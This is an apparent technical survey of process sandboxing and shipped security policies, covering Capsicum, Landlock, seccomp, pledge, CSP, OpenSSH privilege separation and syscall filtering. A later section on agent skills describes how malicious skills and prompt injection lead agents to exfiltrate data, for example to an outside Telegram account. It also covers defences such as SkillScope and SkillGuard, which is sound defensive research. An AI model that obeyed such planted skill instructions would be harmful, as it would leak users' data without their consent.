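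The developer can also restrict each descriptor. An ordinary Unix descriptor is more powerful than it looks. Anderson notes that even one opened only for reading lets a process change the file's permissions. Capsicum attaches a list of rights to each descriptor, and a file opened through a directory gets its rights from the directory's descriptor. Computer scientists call such a combination of a resource and permitted operations a capability. For the decompressor, the policy looks like this:

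```c
cap_rights_t r;
int archive = open("photos.zip", O_RDONLY);
int out = open("out", O_RDONLY | O_DIRECTORY);
cap_rights_limit(archive, cap_rights_init(&r, CAP_READ, CAP_SEEK));
cap_rights_limit(out, cap_rights_init(&r, CAP_LOOKUP, CAP_CREATE,
                                      CAP_MKDIRAT, CAP_WRITE, CAP_SEEK));
cap_enter();
```

The process can now read the archive and seek within it (`CAP_SEEK`), and it can create and write files under `out`. The kernel checks these rights whenever the process uses a descriptor. If an archive entry is named `../../.profile`, the kernel rejects the path because it leads outside `out`. The kernel checks the path while following it, so an intruder can't redirect a link between the check and the use. By default, a forbidden call returns an error and the process continues.

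A process cannot leave capability mode or restore a right it has removed, and its children inherit these limits, even when they run another program. But a helper outside the sandbox can extend the process's access in a controlled way by sending it a new descriptor, for instance when the user picks a file in a dialog.

The drawback is that the program has to be organised around descriptors. The decompressor must create every file relative to `out`, and a library that tries to open its settings by path halfway through will fail. For some programs the change is small. In bhyve, which runs virtual machines on FreeBSD, it took fewer than a dozen added lines to open a directory of message files in advance, restrict the output descriptors and enter capability mode.

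### Landlock

Landlock gives ordinary Linux programs the control over directories that seccomp lacks. The developer first lists the kinds of action that the kernel should restrict, such as writing to files or making network connections. The kernel then denies those actions except where a rule allows them. A set of such rules is a ruleset. The version for the decompressor, adapted from the sample code in Salaün's manual, again starts after the program has opened the archive:

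```c
struct landlock_ruleset_attr limits = {
    .handled_access_fs  = ALL_FILE_RIGHTS,
    .handled_access_net = ALL_NETWORK_RIGHTS,
    .scoped = LANDLOCK_SCOPE_SIGNAL
            | LANDLOCK_SCOPE_ABSTRACT_UNIX_SOCKET,
};
int rules = landlock_create_ruleset(&limits, sizeof(limits), 0);

struct landlock_path_beneath_attr out = {
    .parent_fd = open("out", O_PATH | O_CLOEXEC),
    .allowed_access = LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_MAKE_DIR
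                    | LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_MAKE_REG
                    | LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_WRITE_FILE
                    | LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_TRUNCATE,
};
landlock_add_rule(rules, LANDLOCK_RULE_PATH_BENEATH, &out, 0);
landlock_restrict_self(rules, LANDLOCK_RESTRICT_SELF_TSYNC
                            | LANDLOCK_RESTRICT_SELF_NO_NEW_PRIVS);
```

The two names that begin with `ALL` stand for the complete lists of rights in the manual. The single rule lets the process create directories and regular files under `out`, write to them and shorten them. No rule allows network connections, so the kernel refuses all TCP and UDP connections. The `scoped` line prevents the process from signalling processes outside the sandbox or connecting to one type of local socket that those processes created.

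When the process opens a file, the kernel looks for a rule on the file or on any directory above it. For `out/beach.jpg` it finds the rule on `out`. For `.profile` it finds none, so the call fails. By default the kernel also logs the denial, because a program that breaks its own rules probably has a bug or has been compromised. The kernel doesn't repeat the check when the process later reads or writes an open file, so the archive stays usable.

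A process can never remove a ruleset, but it can add more, up to 16 layers, and the kernel allows an action only if every layer allows it. Child processes inherit all the layers, which also remain in force after `execve`. As with seccomp, a process can apply a ruleset without administrator's rights if it sets `no_new_privs`. A restricted process also cannot take control of less restricted processes through the debugging interface, which would otherwise be an easy way to escape its limits.

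Landlock leaves an action unrestricted if the developer doesn't list it. Salaün designed it this way so that a kernel update would not make an old program's sandbox stricter and break the program. But a developer who forgets to list network connections leaves the network open. With pledge, a program instead loses any ability the developer forgets to list.

Landlock cannot yet stop a process from looking up a file's size or changing its permissions. An intruder in the decompressor who cannot read Ana's private keys could still make them readable to everyone else on the machine. Landlock's network rules name a port but not a host, so a program allowed to connect to port 443 can do so on any machine. The network rights also cover only TCP and UDP, so an intruder could try a related protocol such as Multipath TCP.

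On Linux, the best policy for the decompressor combines Landlock with a seccomp filter, which can close several of these gaps. Once Landlock controls access to paths, the filter can allow `openat` without a supervisor. The filter can also block all socket creation and the calls that change permissions by file name.

#### What changed in 2026

Landlock gained new controls with each kernel release in 2026, and some closed serious gaps. Many programs run several threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time and share memory. Landlock used to restrict only the thread that called it and any children that thread created later. An intruder in that thread could therefore act through an unrestricted thread by changing the data it used. For Linux 7.0, Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.0-rc1*, added an option to restrict the whole process at once. It replaces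 any Landlock rules the other threads had, even stricter ones. Seccomp's similar option instead fails and identifies a conflicting thread if another thread has installed its own filters, according to Void Linux's *seccomp*.

In Linux 7.1, the changes in Salaün's *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.1-rc1* (2026) extended Landlock to sockets that appear as files. Many background services accept requests through such sockets, and some will start programs for a user. Before then, a sandboxed process that could reach one of these services might have used it to do what the sandbox forbade.

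Salaün's *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.2-rc1* (2026) added UDP controls to Landlock in Linux 7.2. Programs use UDP for tasks such as looking up host names. Before this release, an intruder could send stolen data over UDP even if the developer had blocked every TCP connection. Landlock's TCP check also failed to cover TCP Fast Open, which lets a process start a connection by sending data instead of making the usual call. Matthieu Buffet fixed this in July, according to Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock fix for v7.2-rc4*.

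The next release, Linux 7.3, came out on 18 October, according to *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). The release added the last option in the code above, which sets `no_new_privs` only if the kernel has accepted the ruleset. Previously, developers had to set the attribute in a separate call, and it stayed set even if the ruleset then failed.

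Salaün's October 2026 manual also describes new Landlock rules concerning user namespaces. A user namespace is a separate environment in which an ordinary user holds an administrator's powers over that environment's resources. (Linux calls these powers capabilities, but they are unrelated to Capsicum's.) These powers let a process reach kernel code otherwise open only to administrators. Salaün's *[PATCH v2 0/9] Landlock* (2026) lists several kernel flaws that attackers could exploit only in this way, including two from 2026 nicknamed Dirty Frag and Fragnesia. The new rules let a program give up the ability to create namespaces and to use these powers. The rules are missing from the summary in Salaün's *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.3-rc1* (2026), so they will probably arrive in a later kernel.

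All of these controls depend on the kernel version. A program that has to run on older kernels must check which controls are available and leave out the rest.

### Fine control or simplicity

The table compares the mechanisms as an ordinary program would use them without a helper. With all five, the program can still use descriptors it opened during set-up.

| Mechanism | What the program declares | When the kernel checks | What a violation causes | Can the process loosen it? | What a program started with `execve` inherits | Can it confine the decompressor to `out`? |
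|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seccomp | A filter over call numbers and raw arguments | Before each system call | Whatever the filter specifies, from a log entry to death | No | All filters | No |
| Pledge | Names of subsystems | At each system call | Death by SIGABRT, or an error if the developer chose that | No | Only the `execpromises`, if set | No |
| Unveil | Visible paths and permissions | When the process looks up a path | An error | Yes, until the program locks the list | Nothing | Yes |
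| Capsicum | Rights on each descriptor, then capability mode | When the process uses a descriptor or a name | An error by default | No | Capability mode and the rights on any descriptors passed on | Yes |
| Landlock | Restricted actions and exceptions for paths and ports | When the process opens a file or performs another restricted action | An error and usually a log entry | No | All rulesets | Yes, apart from actions it can't restrict |

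Developers disagree about how much detail a policy should be able to express. De Raadt objected that seccomp's filter is one more program to get right. The history *Pledge* likewise calls pledge's loss of granularity "a cheap price to pay" for ease of use. It contrasts pledge's spread through OpenBSD's own programs with a short list of seccomp users, mostly large projects such as Android, Chrome and systemd.

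This is good evidence that pledge is easy to adopt, but OpenBSD's developers had the advantage of maintaining those programs themselves, so they could rearrange the code to suit it. The same history expresses doubt that this approach will work for large programs developed outside OpenBSD. Even inside OpenBSD, a search in December 2019 found more than two dozen calls to pledge that allowed both network access and writing or creating files. Some of those programs may have used unveil elsewhere in their code, but an intruder who took over one of the others could have both altered files and contacted the outside world.

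Finer control is useful because broad categories grant powers a program doesn't need. Under pledge, a program that connects only to port 443 has to promise "inet", which covers every port, while Landlock can allow that port alone. Capsicum can let a process read one file and write to another without giving it any general power to read or write.

Anderson, who helped develop Capsicum, objects to both seccomp and pledge for a different reason. System calls overlap, so a policy that lists them can easily forbid an operation under one name and allow it under another. He argues that because seccomp lets the programmer check anything, the programmer has to check everything. He proposes a single principle instead, that a process may get new resources only through those it already holds. His objection to seccomp's complexity still applies, but his objection to pledge is weaker now that unveil exists.

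Finer control is also not always worth having. Landlock's namespace rules use a single permission for creating a namespace, entering one and holding a reference to one. *[PATCH v3 00/12] Landlock* considers separate permissions but rejects them because all three actions expose the same kernel code to attack, and splitting them would complicate the interface without stopping any distinct kind of attack.

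The decompressor needs a limit that separates the directory `out` from the rest of Ana's files. Seccomp can't make that distinction, although it can tell a write of 4,096 bytes from one of 4,097. Unveil is much less precise about system calls, but it can set this limit with one short call, and a developer on OpenBSD would have little reason to want anything more elaborate.

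## Policies shipped with the program and enforced by its host

A developer can also attach a policy to the software and leave enforcement to the host. The host is whatever runs the software, such as a web browser, a language runtime or the loader that loads a program into memory. Hosts can apply rules that the kernel can't. The kernel handles a web page as bytes from a network connection, but a browser separates those bytes into text, images and scripts, so it can restrict only the scripts.

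### Content Security Policy

Suppose a shop's website lets customers post reviews, and a bug makes it copy their text into the page unchanged. An attacker posts a review containing a script. Every visitor's browser runs the script as if the shop had written it, so the script can place orders or send the visitor's details elsewhere. This is called cross-site scripting, or XSS.

Content Security Policy (CSP) lets the shop tell browsers which scripts belong on its pages. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), a draft of the standard, presents it as a second line of defence, which limits the harm when a site's own handling of input has failed. The shop sends the policy in a header, a line of information that arrives before the page:

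```text
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'nonce-k7Qz2mVx9TfB4wLr'; object-src 'none'; base-uri 'none'
```

The first directive, `script-src`, controls scripts. Here it contains a nonce, a random value that the server generates afresh for each response and also writes on its own scripts:

```html
<script nonce="k7Qz2mVx9TfB4wLr" src="/cart.js"></script>
```

The browser runs only scripts with the matching nonce. The attacker wrote the review before the server generated the nonce, so the injected script can't include it. The other two directives block ways around this rule. `object-src 'none'` blocks plug-ins such as Flash, which could run scripts of their own. `base-uri 'none'` stops an injected tag from changing the site address that the browser puts in front of `/cart.js`. Without that directive, the browser could fetch the attacker's file and run it under the shop's nonce.

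A strict policy can easily break a page, so developers can first send it in a header named `Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only`. The browser then doesn't enforce the policy but can report what it would have blocked. A site can send this header alongside the regular `Content-Security-Policy` header to test a stricter policy while still enforcing its current one.

Scripts on the page can't withdraw the policy. If a page has several policies, the browser applies all of them, so an attacker who injects another can only add restrictions. CSP doesn't protect visitors from a dishonest shop, which could leave out the header.

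### Policies that blocked nothing

Many sites have deployed CSP in a form that doesn't stop the attack it was designed for. In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues searched a Google index of about 106 billion web addresses and found 26,011 distinct policies. An attacker could easily bypass 94.72% of them. The share was almost the same, 94.68%, for the 22,425 policies left after excluding those that were in report-only mode or didn't try to control scripts.

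The main reason was the keyword `'unsafe-inline'`, which allows any script written directly into the page, including one in a review. It appeared without a nonce in 87.63% of the enforced script policies. Weichselbaum and colleagues also reported that 99.34% of hosts with a policy got no benefit against XSS. That figure is weaker evidence about developers in general, because about a million of the 1.66 million hosts ran one of five e-commerce applications, which shared a few policies.

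Most policies at the time listed trusted hosts instead of using nonces. The researchers could bypass 51.05% of the 2,437 stricter policies, which avoided the obvious mistakes. Many of the bypasses used an old technique for sharing data between sites, in which a host returns its data inside a call to a function that the requester names. An attacker can put code in place of the function's name. The host sends the code back as the beginning of a script, and the browser runs it because the host is on the list.

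Such a service is harmless until some other site's policy lists the host, so its owner has little reason to change it. Fourteen of the 15 most commonly listed hosts had a weakness that an attacker could use. The median policy listed 12 hosts, and the researchers could bypass 94.8% of policies of that length. They recommended nonces instead of lists of hosts. Chromium's *Web Mitigation Metrics* now counts script restrictions as reasonable only if they rely on nonces or on hashes, which are fingerprints of a script's exact contents.

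The newest large measurement is a crawl from 13 June 2026, published in Report URI's *10 years of watching the web*. Of the 819,002 popular sites that responded, 170,057 had a policy. Of those policies, 46.8% contained `'unsafe-inline'` and 24.7% a nonce. Report URI sells a service for collecting CSP reports, so it has an interest in showing that policies need work.

These numbers look much better than those from 2016, but they cover all policies, including many that don't restrict scripts at all. HTTP Archive's *Security*, a chapter of the 2025 Web Almanac, found that the two most common policies, about 41% of the total, only required encrypted connections or stopped other sites from embedding the page. Among policies that did restrict scripts, 92% contained `'unsafe-inline'`. Browsers ignore that keyword when a nonce is present, so some of these policies were sound. But only about 20% of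 script policies contained a nonce, so about 72% or more had the keyword without one. The samples differ too much for a precise comparison with 2016, but most script policies probably still don't stop XSS.

Developers keep `'unsafe-inline'` because removing it means finding every inline script on the site, including those added by outside advertising or analytics code. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which 86% of sites couldn't do without the keyword because their scripts added inline code to the page. Report-only mode helps developers find such code, but a study of policies from 2012 to 2018, which *Fetch Me If You Can* (2026) summarises, found that 56% of sites never switched to enforcement.

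A company that does this work thoroughly may gain a lot. According to Report URI's *Client-Side Security Reporting*, XSS's share of Google's payments to outside bug finders fell from 30% in 2018 to 4.1% in 2023, after Google adopted CSP. Other defences, or larger payments for other kinds of bug, could explain part of the fall.

### Checks inside the program and proofs attached to it

A host can also build the checks into the program. Úlfar Erlingsson and Fred Schneider developed this method around 1999 and called the result an inlined reference monitor. Before the program starts, a rewriter adds code in front of every operation that the policy mentions. For Schneider's rule that a program may send nothing after it has read a file, the additions would amount to this:

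```text
before each file read:      has_read = true
before each network send:   if has_read, halt the program
```

The rewriter can omit a check if it can tell in advance that the check will always pass. A policy of this kind can also refer to events that never reach the kernel, such as one function calling another. In 2000 Erlingsson and Schneider used the method to rebuild one of Java's access controls, which examines the chain of function calls behind a request. One of their versions ran about as fast as the original.

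Because the checks are in the program's own memory, the rewriter has to protect them from an intruder. Java's rules already prevent a program from writing to arbitrary memory or jumping into the middle of a function. For ordinary machine code, the rewriter can add instructions that keep every write and jump within a permitted area. The user has to trust the rewriter, because any operation it misses goes unchecked.

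Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee presented in 1996, needs no checks while the program runs. The host publishes a safety policy, and the developer supplies the program with a mathematical proof that it complies. The host derives the statement to be proved from the program's instructions, checks the proof, and runs the program only if the proof is valid.

Suppose a kernel accepts small programs that sort network packets. It guarantees that each packet has a length n of at least 64 bytes, and its policy forbids reading past the end. If a program reads byte 23, counting from zero, the host requires a proof of:

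n ≥ 64 ⇒ 0 ≤ 23 < n

This is true, so the developer can prove it. If an attacker changes the program to read byte 80, the host requires a proof that 80 < n. No valid proof exists, because 80 < n is false for a 70-byte packet. The host therefore doesn't need to know who wrote the program or whether someone altered it in transit. An altered program that still matches its proof is also safe under the policy.

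Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters written in assembly language. Each proof needed checking only once, which took one to three milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than those made safe by the other methods they tested. Producing the proofs was the difficult part. A valid proof establishes only that a filter obeys the published policy, so a filter that never reads past the end of a packet can still sort packets wrongly.

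### Permission flags in Deno and Node.js

Deno and Node.js run JavaScript programs outside the browser. In Deno, a program has no access to files or the network unless the person starting it grants some:

```text
deno run --allow-read=data --allow-net=api.example.com report.ts
```

This program can read files in `data` and connect to one named host, whereas Landlock can restrict connections only by port. Since Deno 2.5, developers can also write the permissions in the project's `deno.json` file, and users apply them with the flag `-P`. A running program can give up more of its permissions by calling `Deno.permissions.revoke()`.

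Deno's documentation describes several limits to this protection. All code in the same thread has the same permissions, so a package installed to format dates can read everything the program can read. If the user grants `--allow-run`, the program can start other programs, and Deno's restrictions don't apply to them. Native libraries, which `--allow-ffi` permits, also run outside the restrictions. For untrusted code, the documentation recommends further layers of protection, such as kernel limits or a virtual machine.

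The Node.js documentation is more cautious about what its flags achieve. A user switches on the permission model with `--permission` and grants exceptions with flags such as `--allow-fs-read`. The documentation compares the model to a seat belt because it keeps trusted code from touching files by accident, and warns that malicious code can bypass it. Programs can also follow symbolic links from a permitted directory to files elsewhere, and use files that are already open.

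Both runtimes perform these checks inside the process, so a developer worried about bugs in the runtime also needs the kernel to restrict the process.

### Manifests for agent skills and tool servers

Developers now attach declarations to software for agents too, but often nothing enforces them. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Agent Skills' *Specification* lets its author add a line such as:

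```text
allowed-tools: Bash(git:*) Read
```

The specification defines the field as a list of tools that are "pre-approved to run", although the example looks like an allowlist that confines the skill to reading files and running the version-control program `git`. Support for the field varies between agents. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that at least one major agent stops asking the user to confirm the listed tools and leaves all the others available. Anthropic documents the same behaviour for a similarly named option in its programming kit, where developers must use a separate list to deny tools.

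Pandey and colleagues scanned 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. Of the 6,061 whose headers the scanner could read, only 770 declared any tools. Of those 770 declarations, 59% understated what the skill could do, 39% listed more than the skill needed, and some did both. Overstated lists do more direct harm than understated ones because they needlessly remove confirmation prompts. The scanner used language models to judge what each skill could do. The researchers' company built it, and nobody outside the company has evaluated it.

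On phones, researchers have usually found the opposite problem, with apps requesting more permissions than they need. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. An Android app can't use a permission it hasn't requested, so developers request generously, whereas a skill works just as well if its author declares nothing.

Tool servers raise a similar problem. They offer agents tools such as a calendar or a database, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, and can label each tool as destructive or read-only. The protocol requires the agent's harness to treat these labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) points out that a label protects the user only if it causes the harness to ask for confirmation. In a census of 98,291 tools, *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) found that 26.0%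 had no labels. Another 39.9% had the same set of labels, and a single publisher accounted for much of the labelling, so a label may not reflect a decision about that particular tool.

A manifest becomes a policy when the harness enforces it. *SkillGuard* (2026) describes such a system. In one test, the researchers gave a document-editing skill a hidden script that sent data to the web. The skill's manifest allowed reading files but not posting to the web, so SkillGuard blocked the script before it ran. SkillGuard uses a language model to work out what access a script needs, and the model can be wrong. The design in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) instead analyses the skill's code before installation and then runs it in a sandbox that grants only the declared powers.

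Even an enforced manifest can grant a harmful combination of permissions. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) describes a test in which a prompt injection exploited an agent's permissions to read its conversation history and to send Slack messages.

### SkillScope

Whether a skill has too much power can depend on what the user asked for. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real skill that records and charts periods of concentrated work. If a user asks to see last week's chart, the skill also tells the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect the computer's network settings and command history. Sending the report would be reasonable if the user had asked for it, so a fixed list of permitted tools would be either too strict or too loose.

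SkillScope first maps the skill's instructions and scripts as a graph of actions, and a language model picks out those that don't clearly fit the skill's stated purpose. It then generates user requests that would lead the agent to each suspicious action. For each request it runs the skill twice in an isolated environment, once unchanged and once without the action, and a model compares the runs. An action a is over-privileged for a request p if

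¬Auth(a, p) ∨ Unnec(a, p)

where Auth means that the request authorises the action, and Unnec means that the agent can complete the task without it.

SkillScope identified 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills in a hand-labelled test set and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 100. Wu and colleagues then applied it to 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and confirmed excess privilege in 6,590, or 9.6%. The written instructions caused the problem in 5,541 of these and the scripts in 1,498, with some overlap, so checking only a skill's code would miss most cases.

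SkillScope also rewrites skills so that an over-privileged action happens only when the request calls for it. In the labelled set, this reduced the number of such actions during tasks from 472 to 54. The agents still completed all 249 legitimate tasks, compared with 144 when the researchers deleted the actions instead. In four commercial coding agents, the rewritten skills prevented between 86% and 90% of the over-privileged actions.

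This is a useful repair for careless skills, and much better than deleting the actions. But SkillScope writes its conditions into the skill's instruction file, and the agent's model decides whether each one applies, so nothing outside the model enforces them. Wu and colleagues report that the model sometimes overlooked a condition among the surrounding instructions, which accounts for some of the 54 remaining cases. The tests also used ordinary requests, so they don't show how well the conditions would work against an attacker who tries to persuade the model that the user wants the report sent.

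### Who reads it, who enforces it and who can edit it

Someone judging a policy shipped with a program should ask what reads the policy, what stops a forbidden action, and whether the code it covers can change it. If nothing stops a forbidden action, the policy is only information, though it may still help a reviewer.

| Policy | What reads it | What stops a forbidden action | Can the covered code edit it? |
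|---|---|---|---|
| CSP header with nonces | The browser | The browser | No, unless an attacker controls the server |
| Inlined reference monitor | The rewriter | Checks inside the program | No, if the rewriter protects the checks |
| Proof-carrying code | The host | The host, by refusing to run the program | No, because the host keeps the policy |
| Permissions in `deno.json` | The Deno runtime | The Deno runtime | Yes, for the next run, if it may write to the file |
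| `allowed-tools` in a skill | The harness | Nothing | Yes, if the skill can write to its own folder |
| Labels on a server's tools | The harness | The harness, if it acts on them | Yes, the server writes them |
| SkillScope's conditions | The model | Only the model's own conduct | Yes, if the skill can write to its own folder |

Developers easily overlook the last column because the answer can change after they approve the software. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) notes that a harness which accepts a tool server typically also accepts any tools the server adds later. A skill that can write files may be able to change more than its own policy. Many coding agents read standing instructions at start-up from files such as `AGENTS.md`, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) warns that a skill could alter these files and so affect later sessions that don't use it. A developer can prevent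 this by having the kernel make the instruction and policy files read-only for the agent and everything it starts.

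## Placing, writing and testing the limit

With any mechanism, the program should do its privileged work and open what it needs, then apply the limit, and only then read untrusted input. A web server, for example, uses administrator's rights to open port 443 and read its private key, opens its logs, gives up the rights it no longer needs, and then starts accepting connections. *SYSPART* (2023), which describes a tool for narrowing servers' permissions, calls the moment between setup and serving the transition point. In most servers it comes just before the main loop.

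Some programs narrow their permissions more than once. *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* (Alhindi and Hallett, 2024) describes `xwallpaper`, which sets the desktop background. On OpenBSD, it starts with six pledge promises, including ones for network access and reading files, and later keeps only "stdio".

Other programs have to be restructured before a limit can be applied. The server `gmid` delivers pages and sometimes runs a script to produce one. Under seccomp and Capsicum, the scripts would inherit the server's limits and might fail, so the developer split the server into two processes. One listens to the network under a strict limit, and the other runs without that limit and starts the scripts.

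### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

OpenSSH's server, `sshd`, lets people log in to a machine over the network. It can't finish its privileged work before reading untrusted input, because it needs administrator rights to check a password and start a session for the right user, and it can do neither until a stranger sends it data.

In 2002 Niels Provos and Markus Friedl solved this by splitting the job between two processes, a design called privilege separation. Provos's *Separating OpenSSH's Privileges For Safety* explains that an unprivileged process handles all the network data, while a privileged one, the monitor, decides whether the login succeeds. According to the OpenSSH notes distributed with FreeBSD, the unprivileged process runs before login as a special user named `sshd` and sees an empty directory in place of the file system. Newer versions also put it in a kernel sandbox. An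 intruder who takes it over can send requests to the monitor but can't open the machine's files. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) reports that the split prevents known vulnerabilities in earlier versions, including some that were unknown when the split was written.

The monitor has no such limit, and in 2024 the security firm Qualys found a serious flaw there (CVE-2024-6387). Qualys' *regreSSHion* (2024) explains how it works. The server gives each client 120 seconds to log in. When the time runs out, the kernel sends the process an alarm signal, which interrupts whatever the process is doing and runs a short function called a signal handler. In the affected versions, the handler wrote a log message, and on most Linux systems the logging function allocates memory. If the alarm arrives while the process is updating its memory records, the handler uses inconsistent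 records. An attacker who has filled the memory with suitable data can then make the process run the attacker's code.

To exploit this, the attacker has to keep the privileged process busy at the right instant. Qualys did this by sending a public key just before the deadline. The unprivileged process parsed the key and passed it on as usual, the privileged process began to parse it again, and the alarm interrupted the second parse. The attacker got an administrator's powers without logging in. The limits on the unprivileged process made no difference, because the attacker never had to take it over.

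The attack needed about 10,000 attempts on a 32-bit version of Debian. At 100 connections every two minutes, those attempts take three to four hours, but Qualys needed twice as long because it guessed a necessary memory address correctly only half the time. Qualys tested the attack only on virtual machines and had not finished a version for 64-bit systems when it published.

OpenSSH's developers had already fixed this flaw after Mark Dowd reported it in 2006. They made the handler exit immediately instead of logging. In October 2020, a reorganisation of the logging code accidentally removed the line that made it exit.

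While reviewing Qualys's work, Solar Designer (2024), in *Re: CVE-2024-6387*, found a similar flaw on the other side of the boundary, in the unprivileged process of OpenSSH 8.7 and 8.8, mainly in versions that Red Hat had modified. Its immediate impact was lower because a successful attacker would get only that process's reduced rights. The flaw illustrates how much a bug's location matters, though the comparison rests on the design because nobody had tried to exploit the flaw at the time.

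OpenSSH's developers have since reduced the code that a stranger can reach. They fixed the 2024 flaw by moving the logging out of the signal handler and into the process that listens for connections. In 2025, *release 10.0* moved the login code into a separate program, so that it no longer shares memory with the code for the rest of the connection. *Release 10.4* (July 2026) added stricter checks on data that the separated processes pass to each other. *Release 10.5*, a month later, made the server check whether it accepts a key's type before parsing the key. The privileged half is the first place to look when judging a program of this kind, especially what it accepts from the other half.

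### Separate lists for set-up and work

*Programmable System Call Security with eBPF* (2023) points out that a seccomp filter can only become stricter, so the set-up filter must already allow every call the working phase will need. The working phase can do without many of the calls that set-up used. *Temporal System Call Specialization for Attack Surface Reduction* (Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues, 2020) measured the difference in six servers on a version of Linux with 333 system calls.

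Their tool derives both lists from the source code. The programmer names the function where the working phase begins, and the tool traces which functions can be called from there and which system calls they lead to. Tracing calls is difficult in C, where a program often calls a function through a pointer that it sets while running. For one such call in the web server Apache, a standard analysis found 136 possible targets, but only seven were real. Each false target can add system calls that the program never makes. Ghavamnia and colleagues discarded many false targets by checking whether their argument types matched the call. The analysis took three minutes for the smallest server and more than nine hours for the largest.

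| Server | Calls allowed in set-up | Calls allowed in the working phase | Can an intruder still use `execve` in the working phase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nginx | 104 | 97 | No |
| Apache | 94 | 79 | No |
| Lighttpd | 95 | 76 | Yes |
| Bind | 99 | 85 | No |
| Memcached | 99 | 84 | No |
| Redis | 90 | 82 | Yes |

The reductions are modest, but the removed calls are often the ones attackers want. Four of the six servers could drop `execve`, which starts another program. Lighttpd and Redis need it only with an option that is off by default. Ghavamnia and colleagues also picked 17 calls that attack code commonly uses, which gives 102 combinations of server and call across the six servers. Separate lists removed 53 of these, while a method that makes one list for the program's whole life removed 35.

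They then checked the lists against 1,726 variants of known attack code. Depending on the server, the working-phase list blocked at least one call that the code needed in 72% to 85% of the variants, compared with 53% to 72% for the single list. An attacker can still adapt. With only the calls to open, write and close files, an intruder might put a script in the folder of scheduled jobs, and the system would then run it. This is another reason to combine a seccomp filter with Landlock.

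#### Deriving the lists automatically

Static analysis, which examines code without running it, tends to allow too much, but it can also allow too little by missing calls a program makes. *PhaseSeed* (2025) says that Ghavamnia and colleagues' method of matching functions by argument type is unsound for this reason. They checked it by sending each server 100 requests, which could easily miss a rare call.

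PhaseSeed also uses the server's configuration to shorten the list for Lighttpd. Lighttpd can wait for requests with any of three system calls but uses only `epoll` by default, so PhaseSeed removes `select` and `poll`. An administrator who later changed that setting would need a new list.

The alternative is to run the program and record its calls. Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues (2026), in *SysComb*, did this with the test suites of nine servers. They divided each run into start-up, waiting for connections, serving requests and cleaning up. Compared with a single list, a filter that only becomes stricter allowed 21% fewer calls during serving. They also tried giving each phase exactly the calls it used, even if a later phase needed others. This allowed 22% fewer calls than the single list during serving, but it requires a different enforcer, which someone with administrator rights has to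 load into the kernel. The different enforcer therefore adds very little while a server handles strangers' requests, but while the server waits for connections, it raises the reduction from 12% to 48%.

Tracing records only what happens during the trace. The test suites covered 79.3% of the code on average. All nine servers passed their tests under the resulting filters, but Rossi and colleagues had used the same tests to produce the filters, so the passes are weak evidence that the filters work for the remaining fifth of the code.

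The two methods can be combined. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) starts with the overlong list from static analysis and checks the doubtful calls while the program runs. A developer can do much the same for a small program by reading the code and then comparing it with a trace.

### Seven developers and one program

In *Playing in the Sandbox*, Alhindi and Hallett (2025) gave seven developers who had used seccomp before an hour each to limit the same 115-line program, using any documentation they liked. Every two seconds, the program checks whether a port on a remote server is open and writes the result to a log. When the log exceeds 200 bytes, the program renames it and starts another. It also responds to two signals.

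The researchers expected similar solutions, because the program is short and has no hidden behaviour. They got seven different ones.

| Developer | Did it work? | Calls in the filter | Lines added | Where the limit starts | What stood out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Yes | 9 | 19 | Main loop | Forgot the exit call |
| P2 | Yes | 11 | 43 | Main loop | Checked arguments |
| P3 | Yes | 22 | 298 | Main loop | Allowed for other processors and libraries |
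| P4 | No | 1 | 25 | Start of the program | Got stuck on a copied filter |
| P5 | Yes | 26 | 57 | Main loop | Forgot the exit call and allowed too much |
| P6 | Yes | 11 | 58 | Start of the program | Grouped rules by function |
| P7 | Yes | 27 | 45 | Start of the program | Allowed too much |

All six developers who succeeded wrote allowlists. P5 and P7 copied theirs from the output of `strace`, a tool that records a program's system calls. `strace` also records the calls used to load the program and its libraries, and the main loop never needs those calls. Their filters allowed 15 unnecessary calls, including the one that starts other programs, so an intruder could have opened a command line. Rossi and colleagues avoided this problem by recording calls only after the program had loaded.

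P5 pasted the trace into ChatGPT and asked it to write the filter. The first version allowed everything by default, which P5 noticed and corrected. The next version killed the program after a few rounds, when the log had grown long enough to need renaming, because the short trace had not included the rename call. P5 found the cause after a hint from the researchers, and took longer than anyone else who finished.

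P1 and P5 left out `exit_group`, which the program calls when it stops. The main loop works without it. But if the program can't open its log and tries to exit with an error code, the kernel kills it for making a forbidden call, and whoever investigates will look for the wrong problem.

P1's filter was the shortest. It allowed nine calls, which appear to be exactly those the main loop needs. An intruder couldn't start a program or read a file, but could still connect to any machine and overwrite or rename any file the user is allowed to change. P1 thought the filter was adequate as long as the program couldn't execute anything, but this overlooks attacks such as the scheduled script.

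Only P2's filter checked arguments. It allowed writing only to the screen and the two logs, capped the length of each write, and allowed only ordinary internet connections. The check on the logs is weaker than it looks, because a filter can check only a descriptor's number. The program closes and reopens its logs in every round, and the kernel gives each newly opened file the lowest free number. An intruder could therefore close a log, open another file and write to it under the same number.

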